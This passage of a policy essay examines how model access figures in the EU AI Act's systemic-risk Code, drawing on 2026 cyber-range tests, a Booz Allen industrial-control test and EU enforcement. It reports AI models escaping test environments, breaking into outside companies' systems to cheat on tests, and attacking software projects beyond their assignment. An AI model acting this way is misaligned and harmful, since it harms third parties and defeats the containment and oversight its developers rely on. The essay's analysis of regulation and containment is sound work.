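| Broaden the entry on discrimination (CDT Europe) | "Non-discrimination" is an example without the old qualifiers, but is no longer on the main list |
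| Cover unsuitable deployment in critical settings (Hugging Face) | Critical infrastructure is an example of what may be at risk; inappropriate use is a source of risk |
| Treat automated AI research as a risk factor at most (Hugging Face) | It is now a capability that may be a source of risk |

The priorities changed much less. The four specified risks are still largely the ones that the critics called speculative. Hacker and colleagues describe the result as a compromise and doubt that providers will give much attention to other risks. An accident at a waterworks ranks below the four, as discrimination does. A provider must consider it but may conclude that it isn't systemic. If an attacker uses a model to cause the same damage, the risk can come under cyber offence, which every signatory must assess.

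## What tests, incidents and early enforcement show

Researchers can measure the effect of access by changing what a model can reach while keeping the model the same. To measure the effect of capability, they can compare different models with the same access. The best-known test of 2026 compares models. A few others vary access, but almost all of these concern cyberattacks rather than accidents.

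### The same network, different models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its hardest "cyber range", a simulated network for testing attacks, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and each model had to gain administrative control of its research systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

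AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy cyber range and, unlike in its earlier ranges, planted no weaknesses for the models to find. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started with a connection to the network but no login details for its Windows systems. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A provider's list of what each model could reach would have been the same for all three models, so it would not have shown these differences in time and cost.

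The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with the models. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services.

AISI also gave the models more access than it meant to. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Because the fault was in the range, it probably doesn't explain why two models succeeded and one failed, but it makes it harder to know how the two successful models would have done from the intended starting point. A rerun with the fault corrected would be a small test of how much the extra access mattered.

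Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar gap between models on tasks that involve real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%, respectively. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group.

These results favour the critics who want providers to look at capabilities first. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. The Code calls for tiers like this one, which are defined by capability.

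### The same model, different access

The most useful evidence on access comes from Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that scored 18 models on how well they attacked a network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes two versions of the test, one in which the model had an employee's stolen login and a harder one in which it had no login.

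Claude Mythos, the strongest model, took full control both with a login and in the harder version without one. Three other models also took full control, evidently only with the login, since every model except Mythos failed the harder version. The comparison suggests that a single password can decide whether some models succeed and that capability can partly replace access, although the harder version may have differed in other ways.

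Booz Allen then paired Claude Sonnet 5, which had ranked 15th with a score of 13 against 80 for Mythos, with additional attack software. The Next Web considered the result good enough to undercut the whole ranking. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk".

That conclusion supports the Code's entry on access, with two reservations. Software of this kind can organise a model's work as well as give it new tools, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from access alone. Booz Allen also sells cyber defences, and ExecutiveBiz reports that the firm argued against assessing risk one model at a time while launching a product that lures AI attackers away from real systems.

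The entry also covers computing power, for which the evidence is cleaner. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 with different amounts of computing power at run time. Performance rose "log-linearly", which means that each tenfold increase in computing power, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 10 to 100, added roughly the same amount. AISI saw no levelling off in performance.

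A customer can therefore get more out of an unchanged model by paying for it to run longer. This also affects how providers should read their own tests, because a capability score depends partly on the access the tester allowed. AISI has since found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes a model's measured capability and even how fast frontier models appear to improve.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* compares novices using chatbots with novices using an agent that runs commands on their computer. The earlier novices had chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to work on a set of hacking exercises. People with no expertise can now solve all of the exercises in under an hour if they can install the agent, Claude Code. The newer users also have better models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models or the agent mattered more.

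Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that AISI also varied the instructions it gave GPT-6 Astra in simulations where the model could attack software projects outside its assignment. The model did so in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited internet use.

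Telling the model what it may do thus cut the behaviour about thirtyfold. This is a strong argument for clear permissions, which take almost no effort to add. But if a prohibition fails once in 250 runs, a company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would still see about four failures daily. Removing the connection is safer than forbidding its use, provided that the model can't restore it.

### Tests on industrial equipment

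Booz Allen has also tested models on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. OT, or operational technology, is the hardware and software that runs machinery. Starting from a breach of the outer perimeter, the models reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) also reports that they manipulated physical equipment.

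This test is the closest of these to the entry's "physical systems including critical infrastructure", and it makes the danger from an attacker hard to dismiss. But with no failures to compare, the perfect score can't show how much of the result was due to the model and how much to its access. The laboratory's defences may also be weaker or stronger than those of a particular power station.

AISI's study of seven models included a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. AISI notes that its ranges from this period gave the attacker some network access from the start. They also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

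All these tests are about attacks. They don't measure how often a model would send a wrong command if a water utility gave it control of the pumps. A provider could test this in a simulator by running the same model with read-only access to the sensors, then with an operator approving each command, and then with unsupervised control. Comparing the damage across the three runs would directly measure the effect of access.

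### What standard benchmarks leave out

The standard benchmarks, the public question sets companies use to compare their models, don't include such a test. *Bench-2-CoP* sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities in the Code. The study defines affordances but doesn't sort questions by them. It uses 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, one fewer of each than the final Code.

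Few questions test even the capabilities most closely related to access. Only 191 concern the use of tools and 277 the control of physical systems, together about a quarter of 1% of the total. The second figure is probably too high, because an AI model sorted the questions and took 245 of the 277 from a benchmark on social stereotypes, which is unlikely to test the control of physical systems.

The researchers chose mostly exam-style benchmarks and excluded those that measure purely technical skills such as coding, so their figures are of little use for judging newer tests of agents. The gap on access, though, comes from the format, because a written question has no connection that a tester could add or remove. A provider that relied on these benchmarks would have no evidence about access.

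### Access that models obtained

In 2026, several models reached systems they were not meant to reach. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed one such incident in July. Two of its models, including its flagship Sol, got out of a secure test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the test they were taking.

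Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had treated the login details it used as within the scope of the test. Anthropic has reported similar incidents.

During a routine evaluation at AISI, an outside tester, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI later tightened the security of its tests and investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had acted this way.

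The Code's entry refers to "access" without specifying who provides it. Much of the argument about providers and operators assumes that a company connects the model to a tool, but a model may also obtain access for itself. At Google, the model could already look things up online and went further than the testers intended. At OpenAI, according to Stan, the models also obtained the internet connection themselves.

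An inventory of a model's official connections would miss this second kind of access. A provider has to estimate what the model could reach if it tried, which depends on the model's capabilities and on how well its surroundings contain it. In March 2026, AISI released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of the isolated environments they run in. A provider could use it to test obtained access directly before connecting the model to anything.

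The legal objection to the entry is also weaker when a model obtains access itself rather than being given it. Any model can mishandle a pump it is connected to, but far fewer can break into the pump's controls from outside, so this risk is much more plausibly "specific to" the most advanced capabilities.

A model that fails a hard test may still escape containment. If the Sol in OpenAI's July incident was GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that never solved Zero Energy had already broken into a real company. A well-defended range can show that a model is dangerous, but it can't rule out danger, because many real networks are easier to enter.

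These incidents involved technology companies and other outside organisations, and the accounts don't describe damage to water, power or transport. They are therefore evidence more about containment than about the harm that follows when an operator gives a model control of infrastructure. Infrastructure failures also need investigation before anyone counts them as evidence. For example, the outages in the United States in November 2026 were not shown to have been caused by AI.

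### The first enforcement

The Code's shortest deadline for reporting serious incidents is for critical infrastructure. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory has two days to send the AI Office an initial report on a serious and irreversible disruption of such infrastructure, compared with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The period begins when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, so it may begin late if the signatory knows little about the systems its customers connect the model to.

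The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. According to Stan, the unit that does this work has 36 staff.

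On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Soares reports that the requests focused on protection against security threats, independent external testing and monitoring after release. The answers on monitoring could show whether providers look for new connections to their models or wait to hear about them.

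The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on these models. An engineering firm that sees a model misbehave at a waterworks can now report it directly to the regulator. This partly answers the objection that the model's provider can't see which systems its customers connect the model to.

Reporting has failed at least once. In May 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. The duty to report applied in May, although the AI Office could not yet enforce it. Two months after the May incident, Stan described the July incident as the first documented case of its kind.

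Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

### Models still in testing

The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". A spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Code's provision for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life is consistent with the Commission's position.

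Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less sure. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built on ideas such as "placing on the market", and sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models that a company hasn't released. A related problem arises in EU product liability law, where a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether that should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

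The Commission and Gori differ partly because the Commission describes what providers must do, while Gori mainly asks how the AI Office can make them do it. The doubt about unreleased models is serious for the strongest powers, withdrawal and recall, which make little sense for a model that was never on sale. It is less serious for the other powers. A demand for documents, for example, could still show how a company had contained the model and what it had let the model reach.

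Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient. He told Soares that the AI Office can already obtain access to models, run its own evaluations and require mitigations, and that it now needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. His point about resources is hard to dispute, since the unit has 36 people, but more staff would not answer Gori's question.

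Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is more concerned with preventing the next incident. A provider whose model is restricted can say it has fixed the problem or moved to another model. Pandit suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments under the Code, and clarifying which mitigations regulators could require. One possible mitigation is restricting a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem.

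An order to disconnect a model from the internet would limit its access directly, unlike the mitigations that the Code lists. It would also make it harder to test the model with the tools it will have in use, though a simulated internet could partly meet that need. OpenAI's models reached the real internet from an environment that was meant to be secure, so such an order would work only if the provider could also show that the model can't reconnect itself.
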